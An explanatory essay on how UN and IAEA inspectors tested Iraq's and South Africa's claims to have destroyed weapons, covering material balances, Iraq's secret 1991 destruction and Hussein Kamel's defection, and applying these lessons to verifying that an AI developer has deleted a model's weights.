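# Secret Weapons Destruction in Iraq and South Africa, and Its Lesson for Deleting AI Models

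## What counts as proof that a weapon has been destroyed?

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of its chemical, biological and missile arsenal, and kept too little evidence to prove it later. South Africa secretly dismantled its six finished nuclear devices at about the same time. Both governments later told international inspectors that the weapons no longer existed. Inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998, and again for a few months before the 2003 war, but never fully confirmed its account. South Africa disclosed its former weapons programme in March 1993, and by September the inspectors reported that their findings agreed with the government's account. Outsiders now face a similar problem in deciding whether to believe an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that says it has deleted a dangerous model.

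Four bodies checked weapons programmes in Iraq and South Africa. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1998. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) took over that mandate in December 1999, according to its *Basic facts*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked both countries' nuclear programmes. After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq for banned weapons.

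### Why absence is hard to show

An inspector can prove that a missile exists by finding it, but an empty warehouse is much weaker evidence that its contents were destroyed, because the owner may have moved them. Destruction is harder to verify for liquids than for metal parts, which may survive an explosion and burial. Hans Blix (2003), the chairman of UNMOVIC, reported in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that Iraq had suggested technical ways to measure the anthrax and nerve-agent ingredients it said it had destroyed in 1991. UNMOVIC's experts had little hope of working out how much had been poured into the ground years before.

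In the same briefing, Blix mentioned a document suggesting that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". He warned the Council not to conclude that the agent existed, but also not to rule it out. The phrase describes a gap in the evidence, and people who took it to mean that a stockpile existed misunderstood it.

The strength of the proof depends largely on who was present. In supervised destruction, an outside inspectorate observes or controls the work, so it can count the items beforehand, watch them being destroyed and examine the remains. In unilateral destruction, the owner destroys the weapons with no outside party present, so the event has to be reconstructed later from fragments, paperwork and memory.

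People can also disagree about what "destroyed" means. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) gives the test set by the agency's team that visited South Africa. A component counted as destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if nobody could recognise its function, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. The last criterion is the most useful outside the nuclear field because it measures destruction by the time and money needed to undo it.

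### Declarations and material balances

Checking starts with a declaration, the owner's formal statement of what it made, held, used and destroyed. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a government declares 50 shells and shows inspectors those 50, its declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the government has another 50 hidden.

The IAEA had to work out this seemingly obvious point. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations published by an American government laboratory, former IAEA staff recall a long discussion in the office of Blix, who ran the agency before he ran UNMOVIC. They debated whether correctness implied completeness and decided that it did not. Until then, according to the agency's glossary of safeguards terms (IAEA, 2022), inspectors had concentrated on nuclear material at the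 sites that governments declared. They then discovered undeclared material and activities in some countries, and in 1993 the agency began a programme to get better at checking that declarations were both correct and complete.

Completeness is harder to test than correctness. An inspector can test correctness by looking where the owner points, but testing completeness requires evidence about everywhere else, and usually about the past as well. The standard tool is a material balance, an account that compares everything the owner made or imported with everything it used, destroyed or still holds.

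Suppose an army says it made 100 chemical shells and fired 40 of them in a war, and inspectors watched it destroy another 50. Ten shells remain unexplained. The army may have lost them, miscounted them, destroyed them without recording it, or hidden them, and inspectors can't tell which from these numbers alone. The 100 and the 40 are also the army's own figures. The number missing would be 40 if the army had really made 130 shells, or 25 if it had made 100 but fired only 25. An army that wanted to keep ten shells could claim to have fired 50, and none would appear to be missing.

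UNSCOM called the material balance the cornerstone of its verification work on missiles. In its January report, however, UNSCOM (1999) warned that many of its balances started from totals that Iraq had declared and that had not necessarily been verified. It offered no balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance. The missile balance had a better basis. Iraq declared that it had imported 819 long-range combat missiles, and the supplier gave UNSCOM its own records of deliveries and engine serial numbers, so the starting figure did not rest on Iraq's word alone.

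Nuclear inspectors put the same idea into a formula. For any area where a plant handles nuclear material, the IAEA defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

where *PB* is the measured stock at the start of a period, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out and *PE* is the measured stock at the end. Where the plant handles only countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. For powders, liquids and gases the IAEA expects some difference, because every measurement carries an error, and inspectors therefore compare MUF with the error they would expect.

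That error may exceed the amount of material needed for a bomb. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a plant that handled a tonne of plutonium, that is about 10 kg, and the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from about 8 kg. South Africa made its bombs from highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20 per cent of the isotope U-235. The corresponding threshold for HEU is 25 kg of U-235. So even an honest owner with good instruments may have records that do not exactly match the measured material, and an inspector who demanded an exact match would never finish.

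### What the Security Council required of Iraq

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. UNSCOM later described the resolution's disarmament provisions as a three-step system: full disclosure by Iraq, verification by the inspectors, and destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" under international supervision.

Iraq had 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything the resolution banned. The ban covered all chemical and biological weapons, related stocks and factories, and ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. UNSCOM could inspect the sites Iraq named and any others UNSCOM chose. Iraq then had to hand over its chemical and biological items to UNSCOM and destroy its missiles under UNSCOM's supervision. Parallel provisions required Iraq to make a nuclear declaration and put any material usable in nuclear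 weapons under the IAEA's exclusive control. Iraq had a strong reason to finish quickly, because the ban on buying its exports would lapse only once the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this.

The order of the steps matters as much as their content. Inspectors can check a declared number against the objects while the objects still exist. An owner that destroys them first removes the best evidence for its declaration, even if the declaration is entirely true.

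The system also required Iraq to make disclosures and UNSCOM to verify them. In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse the burden of proof, insisting that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still held banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled access to the most basic information, so a reversal would make serious mistakes likely. Putting the burden on the owner seems right when the owner is withholding records. It seems less fair when the records really are gone, because an honest owner may then have no way to meet that burden.

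In *An Update on Inspection*, his January 2003 address to the Security Council, Blix (2003) said that "declare and verify" had too often become "hide and seek". He said that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq still had banned weapons nor that it had none, and that only evidence and openness could settle the question.

### What a state accepts under IAEA safeguards

South Africa came under different rules in July 1991, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards, the technical measures the agency uses to check that promise.

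A member's safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The government must send the IAEA an initial report listing all of this material. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. South Africa's agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and the country filed its report on 30 October, the last day allowed.

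Inspectors then look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. In its glossary, the IAEA says it aims for credible assurance, not "absolute assurance", and for a risk of early detection that might deter a government from cheating.

Safeguards therefore track nuclear material, whereas Resolution 687 dealt with weapons. An initial report lists the material a state holds and need not include that material's history. Former IAEA staff recall in the PNNL conversations that South Africa had already melted its bomb uranium into ingots when it presented its stock to the agency. A list of that stock could be accurate without showing that the metal had once been inside bombs.

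### The two histories side by side

The IAEA's 1993 report includes a dated chronology of the South African programme, and UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* covers the first months in Iraq. UNSCOM pulled its inspectors out in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes (Council on Foreign Relations, *IRAQ*). Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 (UN News, *Security Council voices full backing for work of UN arms inspectors*, 2003) and left for the last time on 18 March 2003, the day before the war began (Blix, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, 2003).

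| Date | Iraq | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | | Government decides to end the nuclear weapons programme |
| February 1990 | | President orders the dismantling of the devices |
| April 1991 | Security Council adopts Resolution 687; Iraq accepts it and files a first declaration | |
| June 1991 | UNSCOM starts its first chemical weapons inspection | |
| July 1991 | Secret destruction under way | South Africa joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
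| September 1991 | | Last HEU from the weapons programme returns to the state Atomic Energy Corporation; safeguards agreement takes effect |
| November 1991 | | IAEA inspections begin |
| March 1992 | Iraq admits the unilateral destruction | |
| March 1993 | | Government destroys the programme's documents, then announces that the programme had existed |
| September 1993 | | IAEA reports findings consistent with South Africa's account |
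| August 1995 | Iraq hands over a large cache of hidden documents | |
| December 1998 | UNSCOM withdraws its inspectors | |
| December 1999 | Security Council creates UNMOVIC | |
| November 2002 | Inspections resume | |
| March 2003 | Inspectors leave; the invasion begins | |

Iraq committed a violation by destroying weapons alone, because the Security Council had already ordered it to destroy them under supervision. South Africa, however, removed the uranium from its bombs before its safeguards agreement took effect, when it did not yet owe the IAEA an account.

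### Model weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned during training. A computer combines these numbers with a user's input to produce an output. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European data-protection rules, compares holding a model's weights with using the model through a website. Holding the weights gives far more access, because the holder can run any number of queries and examine the model's internals, while a company that offers the model as a service can limit both the queries and what they return. The paper also treats a release of weights as irreversible, even when the developer has shared them only with a known partner.

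An AI developer might announce that it has deleted a model under its safety framework, its published policy on what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. Its position would closely resemble that of a government that says it has destroyed its weapons, though this comparison is an inference from the Iraqi and South African histories. The developer knows how many copies it made and where it put them, and it controls the records and the buildings, while outsiders have only the announcement.

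Proof about one copy of a model does not apply to other copies. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic method that lets the holder of a model prove it produced a new version by running a procedure to remove the influence of particular data. The method does not prove that the old version was erased. The paper notes that an archived copy may remain on the device, and that secure deletion is a separate, difficult problem that often requires trusted hardware.

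The IAEA's test for destroyed components suits AI models well. A model would count as destroyed only if recovering it would take the developer at least as much time and money as training it again. If even one copy survives, the model fails this test, because loading a file takes far less time and money than training. A witness who watches the developer wipe one disk can confirm that the declaration is correct for that disk, but not that it is complete, because other disks may hold copies.

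## What did Iraq destroy in secret in 1991, and why?

In April 1991 Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to list in the declaration that Resolution 687 required. The scientists who had worked on the weapons programmes advised listing everything, because they doubted they could hide large factories and thousands of employees from inspectors who could go anywhere. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer described this argument in *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), a lecture based on captured government records and the personal archives of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors.

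Iraq could hardly deny having missiles and chemical weapons, because it had used both in its war with Iran in the 1980s. It declared part of its stock of each and no biological weapons. On 19 April it said it had no banned nuclear material. Eight days later it admitted only to what it had reported to the IAEA before the Gulf War and to a peaceful research programme, as David Kay, who led IAEA inspections in Iraq, recalled in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

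The concealment had begun before either statement. In *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*, UNSCOM's chairman (Butler, 1998) described an Iraqi document dated 4 April 1991, the day after the Council adopted the resolution. The document showed that a "high-level Committee" had told a plant that designed nuclear weapons how to disguise its work.

### What Iraq declared and what it kept

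Butler gave the Council these figures in June 1998. The "retained" weapons are those Iraq left out of its first declarations. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Weapon | Declared | Retained | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 | 64% |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 | 82% |
| Special missile warheads | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 | 64% |
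| Non-operational launchers | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Chemical weapons, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 | 55% |
| Biological weapons | 0 | all | 100% |

Special warheads are missile warheads made to carry chemical or biological agents. Of the 45 that Iraq retained, 20 were chemical and 25 biological. In the chemical weapons row, an empty shell counts the same as a full one, so the row does not show how much agent Iraq held back. The retained figures also depend heavily on what Iraq said later. Even after the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could not be sure that Iraq had had only 45 undeclared special warheads.

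Iraq's leaders had reasons to want these weapons. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam believed chemical weapons had stopped Iran's massed infantry and missile strikes on Tehran had forced Iran to accept a ceasefire. He also expected sanctions to last three years at most. The Group thought such expectations probably persuaded the leadership that it could make limited concessions, hide the rest and wait. Iraq's intelligence services were less confident. Braut-Hegghammer said they wrote memos complaining that they could not keep up the cover stories for long, even though they assumed inspections would last only months.

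### The secret destruction

Iraq followed the plan for about ten weeks. In late June 1991 an IAEA team under Kay tried to enter sites at Abu Ghraib and Fallujah, west of Baghdad. Iraqi guards kept the inspectors out and fired warning shots over their heads, but the team photographed and filmed undeclared uranium enrichment equipment. Several senior Iraqi officials told the Iraq Survey Group that this inspection triggered the decision to destroy the hidden weapons.

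Accounts differ on who made that decision. On 30 June Iraq set up a committee under Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, to deal with the crisis. On 7 July the committee chose to declare the nuclear programme, and Butler understood that it had also chosen to destroy other weapons in secret. The Iraq Survey Group reported that Saddam gave the order to Kamel in July. Both accounts could be true if the committee proposed the destruction and Saddam approved it. Iraq told UNSCOM that no written order existed. Butler found it hard to believe that nobody had informed the president's office in writing of such an important decision.

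The best account of how the order was passed down comes from Mahmud Firaj Bilal, the scientist who directed the destruction of the chemical and biological munitions. Bilal told the Iraq Survey Group that a senior official, Amir Rashid, ordered him to destroy all of the munitions within 48 hours. Bilal replied that this was impossible. Rashid told him to use the resources of the air force and the missile force, so Bilal gathered colleagues from Iraq's main chemical weapons plant and went to the sites where the munitions were hidden. The Group acknowledged that its heavy reliance on Bilal's word was a weakness in its analysis, although other sources supported parts of his account.

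Iraqi teams blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert. They melted damaged missile parts in foundries and sent the ingots to scrapyards. They dumped parts for gyroscopes, which keep a missile on course, in rivers and canals. Bilal's teams destroyed chemical bombs at the airbases where they were stored. They mixed 157 tons of an ingredient for the nerve agent VX into the soil near Fallujah. They also burned ten tons of a mustard gas ingredient, which they had forgotten about until a month after the other chemicals were gone.

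The Iraq Survey Group concluded that most of the secret destruction happened in July 1991 and that Iraq had finished destroying its old chemical stockpile by the end of the year. The method of destruction affected what anyone could establish afterwards. An expert can recognise the fragments of a blown-up missile, but metal melted into an ingot gives little sign of what it used to be. Butler said that Iraq had deliberately destroyed its missile-making parts and tools in ways that would frustrate inspectors.

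Iraq also kept some items back. It later said it had sent ten semi-trailers of engine parts to a site near Tikrit in July 1991, blown up the contents of nine and taken the tenth to a farm near Baghdad. At least three missiles also remained after that summer. The claim that Iraq destroyed its hidden weapons in 1991 was therefore broadly right, but Iraq kept some of the equipment for making more.

### The admission of March 1992

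In March 1992 Iraq told UNSCOM that it had held back missiles and chemical weapons in 1991 and then destroyed them. It still denied ever having a biological weapons programme. Butler reported that Iraq also tampered with the evidence at some destruction sites by planting, moving and removing pieces of weapons. Iraq also secretly dug up and melted missile parts it had already destroyed, to hide how close it had come to making its own missiles.

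UNSCOM asked for records. In a letter to the Security Council on 17 November 1997, Iraq described the destruction as "entirely unrecorded". It said it had kept no written or visual record because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

The first part of that statement was too strong. Iraq did produce some documents, including records of the destruction of 527 chemical bombs and of the 45 special warheads, according to the Iraq Survey Group. It also offered a diary to support its claim that it had destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents. But it lacked a full record that inspectors could check against the remains.

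It is plausible that Iraq kept no full record of the destruction, even though Resolution 687 had plainly required it to prove its disarmament. In July 1991 Iraq did not intend to tell anyone that these particular weapons had existed, so it had no use for proof that it had destroyed them. A full log would also have listed everything Iraq had hidden, and would have been dangerous to keep while inspectors were searching the country.

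### Why Iraq did not hand the weapons over

By July 1991 Iraq could have admitted to the hidden weapons and let UNSCOM destroy them. Instead it destroyed them in secret and got no credit for it. Iraqi officials later explained this mostly by saying they had been afraid. They told inspectors they had expected an attack, and perhaps the end of the regime, if they admitted to still more weapons, including some that foreigners didn't know about. Braut-Hegghammer noted that several officials gave this explanation independently. Bilal also told the Iraq Survey Group that Kay's inspection had made the government fear a new war with the United States.

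This explanation fits the timing. Kay's team had just caught Iraq lying about its nuclear programme, and a second confession in the same month would have shown that the lying extended to every kind of weapon. Destroying the weapons in secret must have looked like a way to make its April declaration true after the fact and leave inspectors no weapons to find.

Fear of attack was not the only motive. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had destroyed missile parts on its own to hide what it had bought or made and how far the work had succeeded. It had also tested biological weapons on political prisoners, according to Braut-Hegghammer, and senior officials often mentioned the Nuremberg trials when they discussed the risk of prosecution among themselves. The security services had carried out much of the destruction, and the leadership refused to implicate them, so Iraq could not give a convincing account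 of who had destroyed what.

In October 1991 the CIA favoured a different motive. It judged that Iraq was resisting the UN mainly to keep its options open, and only secondarily from fear of exposing its past. Good evidence supports part of this view. Saddam's secretary wrote after his capture that Saddam had told scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds", and that Iraq was to destroy everything except knowledge. Several former officials told the Iraq Survey Group they believed Saddam meant to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, although at least one had never heard him say so outright.

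These motives are compatible, because a government that destroys its weapons out of fear can still be ambitious enough to keep the blueprints. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, the CIA's mistake was that it did not seriously revisit its judgement, even as Iraq gradually became more cooperative over the next few years.

As early as 1992, UN inspectors privately suggested another explanation to Washington and London, that Iraq did not want its neighbours, above all Iran, to see that it was weak. Investigators returned to this idea after 2003. It helps explain why Iraq kept weapons in April 1991 and why it later cooperated only grudgingly with inspectors. It explains the secrecy of July 1991 less well, because if Iraq had wanted Iran to keep fearing its hidden missiles, it would have had little reason to report their destruction eight months later.

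Saddam later told his American interrogators that Iraq had been wrong to destroy weapons without UN supervision. Amir al-Sa'adi, one of his advisers, told the Iraq Survey Group that the decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

### The defection of Hussein Kamel

Once Iraq had lied, each new admission gave the Security Council another reason to distrust it, but continued denial kept the sanctions in place. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) is named after this problem. The problem became acute in early 1995, when UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence that it had made biological weapons. The evidence included large imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria.

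Aziz wanted to admit to the biological weapons and end the matter. Kamel replied that confessing would make the sanctions permanent. Iraq had hidden its biological weapons in its chemical declarations, so admitting to them would reopen the accounting for everything else. As a compromise, Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but falsely denied ever putting them into weapons.

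The compromise nearly worked. UNSCOM had been ready to consider moving the missile and chemical files from investigation to routine monitoring, and some Council members were discussing sanctions relief. On 8 August, Kamel fled to Jordan after a feud within the ruling family, and nobody in Baghdad knew what he would tell the inspectors.

Iraq still had many weapons documents that Kamel could reveal. In April 1991 he had ordered the weapons programmes to hand over their technical documents to the security services, which had since moved them between hiding places. The Iraq Survey Group later reconstructed what happened to the documents in August 1995. Saddam's son Qusay questioned the colonel in charge of them, and the colonel soon received orders to take them out of Baghdad and burn them. His men spent nearly two days burning documents and destroyed about a quarter of them. Then someone suggested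 blaming Kamel, and a convoy drove the remaining boxes by night to a chicken farm he owned.

Rolf Ekeus, then chairman of UNSCOM, was about an hour from leaving Baghdad to meet Kamel in Jordan when an Iraqi official told him that documents had turned up at the farm. Inspectors found about 150 boxes there. They noticed pebbles in the dust on top, as if someone had thrown dirt over the boxes to make it look like they had been there for years.

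UNSCOM had doubts about the farm long before the Iraq Survey Group confirmed them. Butler showed the Council aerial photographs of about ten containers at the farm on 26 July. By 9 August, the day after Kamel left, the photographs showed no containers, and trucks were coming and going. Butler suspected that the security services had sorted the papers and kept the best ones. The boxes held no recipes for chemical agents and nothing useful on how Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. The colonel's bonfire may explain some of these gaps, so they do not prove that Iraq still had the missing papers.

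What survived was still damaging. Iraq withdrew its biological declaration and admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs. UNSCOM learned that Iraq had understated its work on VX and on making its own missiles, and that some banned work had continued after the supposedly full declaration of March 1992, including attempts in 1993 and 1994 to copy the gyroscopes used in Scud missiles. Butler called the 1992 declaration a fraud. In UNSCOM's January 1999 report, which the ambassadors Türk and van Walsum (1999) sent to the Security Council, the inspectors wrote that Iraq had substantially misled them for four years. They had to revise their earlier favourable conclusions, most of which they had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

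### What Kamel told the inspectors

Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM met Kamel in Amman on the evening of 22 August 1995. They talked for about three hours through an interpreter from the Jordanian court. According to Smidovich's notes, in UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its missiles, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself.

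Kamel said that Iraq had no missiles left but had kept the blueprints and the moulds for making more. He said the Special Guards were hiding two Russian launchers, along with computer disks on the nuclear programme. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel called it the first step towards returning to production. A Major Ezzeddin, who joined the meeting late, said that Iraq had hidden two of the moulds on his farm and taken them away in 1992. Butler later gave a similar account of missile tools hidden at the villa of a Major Izzadin, apparently the same man.

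Kamel was a poor witness on dates. He said first that Iraq destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, then that it did so before the inspectors came, and then that it did so within a month of their arrival. He laughed off the suggestion that he was to blame for Iraq's failure to disclose its programmes, although he had designed the policy of disclosing as little as possible. He also scoffed at the story that he had hidden the documents at his farm, and later evidence supports him on that point.

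Kamel's statement about the weapons deserves more weight than his account of his own role. He had broken with the government and said he would work against it, so he had little reason to protect it, and he volunteered other things it was still hiding. Nine years later, the Iraq Survey Group reached much the same conclusion, that Iraq had destroyed almost all of its banned weapons in 1991, leaving a small number of old chemical munitions. But Kamel brought the inspectors no record of the destruction and no count of the weapons destroyed. In August 1995 they had the word of a man who had organised the deception, and they were still learning how far it had misled them.

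In 2003 *Newsweek* revealed the record of this meeting. According to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed*, the magazine also reported that inspectors had kept Kamel's statements secret to bluff Saddam into revealing more. A CIA spokesman called the *Newsweek* report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Smidovich's notes show that *Newsweek* was right about what Kamel had said.

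## How did inspectors test Iraq's claim?

The Security Council created UNSCOM to count Iraq's weapons and watch their destruction. After Iraq admitted in March 1992 that it had destroyed many of them on its own, inspectors had to work out what had been destroyed from craters, scrap metal and Iraqi testimony. In the January 1999 report that Türk and van Walsum sent to the Council, UNSCOM complained that Iraq's conduct had forced it into forensic work that nobody had intended it to do.

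In May 1991 Iraq agreed to give inspectors unusual powers. They could go anywhere in the country without notice, photograph it from the air, interview people, copy records and send samples abroad for analysis. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), they also used ground-penetrating radar, computer forensics and equipment that could drill into a filled chemical munition and sample its contents. In 1991 there was no international system of on-site inspection for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, so UNSCOM had to work out most of its methods as it went along.

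### What photographs and digging settled

Iraq said that 15 special warheads had reached a desert site called Nibai at 10 pm on 8 July 1991 and that its teams had destroyed them there the next day. It produced a document to support this. UNSCOM checked an aerial photograph of Nibai from 9 July, which showed no warheads and no destruction work. UNSCOM described the case to the Security Council in a briefing, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) later published, and asked, "should we accept inaccurate declarations?"

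The same thing happened at Bismayah, where Iraq said it had destroyed missile launchers in July 1991. Iraqi officials took UNSCOM's experts to the spots, and the experts marked them with crosses visible from the air. UNSCOM could then find the same spots in photographs from July 1991, which showed no destruction work either. UNSCOM presented this to Iraq in July 1997, and a month later Iraq changed the date to October 1991. UNSCOM said Iraq had coached its witnesses for six years to repeat the false July date.

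This was Iraq's third version of what had happened to the launchers. Before March 1992 it had said that several were lost in the war with Iran. Iraq had in fact destroyed them. In August 1997 inspectors identified the remains of all ten of Iraq's imported combat launchers, including the five that Iraq had destroyed alone. The false date still mattered because it hid that Iraq had kept launchers for about three months after it claimed to have destroyed them. When UNSCOM asked why Iraq had kept them, Tariq Aziz ordered the Iraqi experts, in front of UNSCOM's chairman, not to discuss it.

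Inspectors had their best results with imported missiles. Iraq said it had fired or used up 686 of its 819. UNSCOM had watched the destruction of another 48, which left 85 that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors dug up the remains and sent them for laboratory analysis, which identified pieces of 83 engines. Because the supplier had also provided serial numbers, UNSCOM's members were satisfied by November 1997 that they could account for 817 of the 819 missiles. Iraq said it had also destroyed seven missiles that it had built itself and described as training missiles, but inspectors found no trace of them.

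Digging also largely confirmed the number of special warheads. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 45, and inspectors recovered fragments of 43 to 45. But explosives experts judged that the fragments did not fit Iraq's claim to have destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had kept some of them beyond July 1991. Iraq also failed to show where it had hidden at least half of the warheads before destroying them. As late as December 1998 it named new hiding places, which UNSCOM could not confirm either.

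### What only records could have settled

By June 1998 inspectors had surveyed and excavated every site where Iraq said warhead remains could be found, and they presumed that nothing was left to dig up. But they had found no remains of about 25 imported and 25 Iraqi-made conventional warheads. UNSCOM's experts had decided in February that Iraq's production and purchase records would be the best way to resolve the question, but Iraq provided none. Conventional warheads are not very alarming in themselves, but UNSCOM worried that a hidden warhead might go with a hidden missile.

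It had the same worry about propellant. Iraq's banned missiles burned a fuel and an oxidiser that no other missile in Iraq used, so a hidden store of either would suggest that Iraq had also kept missiles. Iraq's figures, in tonnes, give the following balances for the fuel and the oxidiser:

$$818 - 661 - 20 = 137$$

$$2{,}895 - 2{,}436 - 52 = 407$$

In each line, the first number is what Iraq said it had imported, the second is what it said it had used, and the third is what UNSCOM had watched it destroy. The results exactly match the amounts Iraq said it had destroyed alone, 544 tonnes in total. This proves very little, because Iraq could have worked out those amounts by subtraction. Iraq gave UNSCOM no documents to support either the imports or the secret destruction, and no inventory of what it had destroyed.

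The accounting for missile engine parts was worse, because Iraq kept changing its story. Inspectors first dug up far fewer parts than Iraq had listed. Iraq then said that in 1992 it had dug up most of the missing parts and melted them. When the ingots did not account for the parts, Iraq said it had dumped the rest in rivers. In 1998 inspectors recovered 300 to 400 kg of the 2 tonnes Iraq said it had dumped.

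UNSCOM gave up counting parts and tried comparing total weights. Iraq said it had melted 77 tonnes of parts and tools, but it showed inspectors 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes. Only 24 of the ingots showed any evidence of missile parts, and the foundries had been melting other metal at the time. UNSCOM then gave up on weights and assessed what Iraq was able to build. Its experts judged that by the end of 1990 Iraq could have assembled a small number of engines, with difficulty, but could not have made or assembled gyroscopes. This finding was useful, but it did not establish what Iraq still had.

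Melting caused the same problem with chemical munitions. Iraq said it had destroyed 29,662 rockets, bombs and warheads on its own. UNSCOM accepted the destruction of about 13,660 of them, but it could not account for 15,900 empty munitions that Iraq said it had melted. Iraq had filled only 854 of the 29,662, and UNSCOM reported about 100 of those as unaccounted for.

A newly found document could also reopen the accounting for Iraq's weapons. In July 1998 inspectors at the headquarters of the Iraqi air force found a document that listed how many chemical munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s. According to the document, Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and refused to return it. UNSCOM said that the discrepancy invalidated the starting point of its chemical accounting, because any bomb that Iraq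 had not dropped on Iran might still have existed in 1991. Iraq later gave the document to UNMOVIC. Blix's figure of 1,000 tonnes of "unaccounted for" chemical agent, which he mentioned to the Council in February 2003, came from this document.

### Mustard shells and nerve agent

Iraq said that shortly after the Gulf War it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas. It argued that nobody needed to account for them, because the mustard would have degraded long ago. UNSCOM tested this argument on a dozen mustard shells that inspectors recovered at a former chemical weapons store in 1997 and 1998. When they sampled the contents in April 1998, the mustard was still between 94 and 97 per cent pure after seven years.

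The result refuted Iraq's argument, since missing shells of that quality would still be usable, but it didn't show that Iraq had the shells. Iraq had handed over 12,792 mustard shells of the same type for destruction, so the missing ones were about 4 per cent of the total. An army could plausibly lose track of that many in the confusion after a war. In July 1998, Iraq gave UNSCOM a progress report on its own investigation, but UN inspectors never found out what had happened to the shells.

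The dispute over the nerve agent VX was harder to resolve. Iraq admitted making 3.9 tonnes of VX but denied putting it into weapons. It said the 20 chemical warheads among the 45 it had secretly destroyed had held only an alcohol, one of the two ingredients of sarin, another nerve agent. Laboratories chosen by UNSCOM then found breakdown products of nerve agents, including VX, on some of the excavated fragments.

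In October 1998 UNSCOM convened a group of experts, including representatives of the three laboratories. The group concluded that the VX products conflicted with Iraq's account. All three laboratories had also found chemicals left by decontamination, which is hard to explain if the containers had held only alcohol. The experts did not say that all three had found VX, so the evidence that somebody had decontaminated the warheads is firmer than the evidence that they had once held VX.

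The finding also cast doubt on the warhead count, which had looked secure. The number of recovered warheads matched Iraq's declaration, but the contents apparently did not. Iraq might have misdescribed the warheads it destroyed or made some that it never declared. UNSCOM said that until Iraq explained the traces, it could not decide whether the fragments accounted for all of Iraq's special warheads.

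Iraq also said it had poured 1.5 tonnes of VX on the ground. Soil from the dump contained a VX breakdown product and a chemical used to stabilise VX, so Iraq had evidently poured some there, but UNSCOM could not estimate how much. Documents might have helped, but Iraq supplied production records only for 1988 and nothing verifiable for 1990.

### The R-400 bombs

Iraq began developing the R-400, an aerial bomb for chemical agents, in April 1990. After invading Kuwait that August, it decided to fill some of the bombs with biological agents as well. The R-400 is the best case for working through a material balance because the bombs met several different fates and left very different amounts of evidence. The figures below come from the report that Türk and van Walsum sent to the Council.

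| What Iraq said had happened | Bombs | What UNSCOM found |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over with sarin ingredients inside | 337 | Counted them all |
| Handed over empty | 58 | Counted them all |
| Lost in the Gulf War, with sarin ingredients inside | 160 | Remains consistent with the number; circumstances unclear |
| Destroyed alone, with sarin ingredients inside | 527 | Remains consistent with the number; supporting documents |
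| Destroyed alone, with biological agents inside | 157 | Remains of up to 60; a document that did not name the agents |
| Melted alone, empty | 308 | No evidence |
| Total | 1,547 | |

UNSCOM put total production at 1,550 and said that Iraq claimed to have destroyed more than 1,000 bombs alone. The rows in the table give 992, so the larger figure is probably a loose rounding. Taking the most generous view of the evidence, the number of bombs with no remains is

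$$1{,}550 - (337 + 58 + 160 + 527 + 60) = 408$$
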